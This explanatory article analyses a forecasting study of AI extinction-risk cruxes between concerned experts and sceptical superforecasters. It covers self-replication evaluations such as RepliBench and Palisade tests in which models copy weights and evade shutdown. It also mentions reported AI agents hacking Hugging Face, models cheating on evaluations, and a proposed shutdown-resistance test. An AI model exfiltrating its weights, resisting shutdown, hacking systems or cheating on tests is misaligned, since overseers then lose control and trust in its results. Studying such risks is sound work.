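| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
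| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Superforecasters think technology able to cause extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly system that sought power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
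| The US and China join a body that sets and checks AI safety standards | 25% | 15% | 17% | 0.10% |

The concerned group cared most about alignment, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technology and real demonstrations of harm. Several popular topics, including American economic growth of 4% a year and a law requiring tests before deployment, had no informational value for the median person in either group. Much of the ranking is noise because each group had eleven people, though the top few questions for the concerned group held up when the organisers resampled the data.

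### Self-replication tests by late 2026

No evaluator appears to have announced all three findings in the shared crux yet, but models have become much better at parts of the task. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from AISI, covers obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that define it) out of a developer's systems, installing them on other computers, and keeping them running. The first five models tested posed no credible threat. They could rent cloud servers and steal weights protected by simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and keeping copies running.

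The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how often successive models succeed at a simplified version of self-replication in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence yet of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

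A model can do well on the separate tasks that replication requires and still fail to replicate. If replication took four stages and a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each one, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The AI Security Institute therefore treats failure on the component tasks as evidence that a model can't replicate, but does not claim that passing them all would prove that it can.

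Results also depend heavily on what counts as replication. *SOCK* (2025) tested eight models in a controlled command-line environment, and they succeeded in 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. The blog *Live in the Future* reports a best success rate of 81% in a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, but in that test the models available only through an online service copied another model's weights rather than their own.

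These results should make the finding look more likely than it did in 2023, which would widen the disagreement between the typical pair. If both now gave it a 60% chance, then by their earlier answers the concerned participant should rise to 26.1% and the sceptic to 0.21%, a gap of almost 26 points.

### Has anyone changed their estimate?

Nobody seems to have published new estimates from the 22 participants, so we don't know whether their views have changed as they forecast. The institute's 2026 panel, which consists of different people, gave a median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 that was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. That makes the pace of progress a fairly strong crux for the panel. In 2023 most questions about capabilities were weak cruxes, but none described anything as extreme as the panel's rapid scenario.

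One of the sceptics' cruxes may already be partly met. The question is whether a developer will try to "disable or destroy" a system that sought power, and autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the question doesn't specify whether stopping some agents, or pausing work on a model, would be enough. Even a clear yes would have raised the median sceptic's estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

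The cruxes about other people's opinions are no easier to score. Nanda, one of the five named alignment researchers, has since given an estimate, but the question does not record what any of the five believed in 2023, so nobody can tell whether an estimate has halved.

### Why both groups would watch their peers

For each group, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The question of whether superforecasters would become more worried had 1.15% of the maximum possible informative value for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. The question of whether alignment researchers would become less worried had 2.43% of the maximum for the concerned group and no value for the sceptics.

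Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant they would simply copy their peers. More likely, participants reasoned that if people whose judgement they trust had changed their minds, those people had probably seen something that would convince them too. Such a question also covers surprises that nobody listed, much as Kriegler's reserve covers missing models. But it is partly circular, because nine of the eleven sceptics belonged to the group of superforecasters whose median they were predicting.

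Learning whether alignment researchers become less worried would also do little to settle the disagreement between the groups. In a typical pair, a concerned participant with an estimate of 30% would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to about 34% if they didn't, while the sceptic's estimate would stay near zero either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the expected gap between their estimates grew by about a tenth.

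### Closer together over a thousand years

The groups agreed more when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over a longer period. These outcomes included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
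| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's total estimated chance of a bad outcome was about 40%, and the sceptics' was about 30%. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected robotics to lag, some important tasks to keep needing people, and society to hold back some powerful systems.

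Part of the agreement comes from the wider definition. The concerned group's final median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, although the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the period to a thousand years then cut the gap to 10 points. The groups still disagreed greatly about extinction this century, and nobody will be able to check the forecasts for later centuries in time to learn from them.

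A quiet decade would reassure the concerned group, which expects most of the danger soon, but it would give the sceptics little evidence about the later centuries, when they expect most of it.

### Writing indicators that people cannot reinterpret

Participants often disagreed in advance about what an event would mean. One sceptic said that a positive finding on replication might not be alarming, because models might have the abilities "only barely" and people would respond with better safeguards. Some concerned participants thought the same finding would be good news, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangers in time. Ten of the 22 thought economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070 would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no difference.

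For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions designed to change people's estimates. The questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to a group of superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

The wording must then specify the test, the threshold, the deadline and the judge. In the replication question, avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies so that a new copy starts whenever one stops, or hiding in a secured computing centre, which is much harder. A tighter question might be whether, by the end of 2028, a model with $1,000 and no human help can keep a copy of its own weights running for 30 days on servers it rents, while a team tries to shut it down. The model would have to succeed in at least three of ten attempts. The wording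 should also specify how to count cheating, which left METR without a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both sides should help choose the judges. In 2023 the organisers did this for a question about American AI regulation, but the concerned group was to choose the panel that would decide whether anyone had solved alignment. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all in response to that panel's verdict.

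Finally, each person should write down the chance of a positive result and what their estimate would be after either result. For the tighter question, a concerned person now at 20% might give a positive result a 40% chance, and move to 26% if it happens and 16% if it doesn't. A sceptic now at 0.1% might give it a 5% chance, and move to 0.5% or 0.08%. In both cases, the average of the two later estimates, weighted by their chances, equals the current estimate after rounding. Both people have also committed to becoming less worried if the deadline passes without a positive result. Anyone who keeps their old estimate at that point has to explain which of their numbers was wrong.

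Even careful people may predict their own reactions badly. The median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after two successive AI disasters, the second larger, at 37% when given ten minutes to think and 17% when given about an hour. Some of the group had also expected new policies to matter little, then lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention. The institute could test such predictions by surveying the same 22 people again in 2030, when all but one of the crux questions will have resolved.
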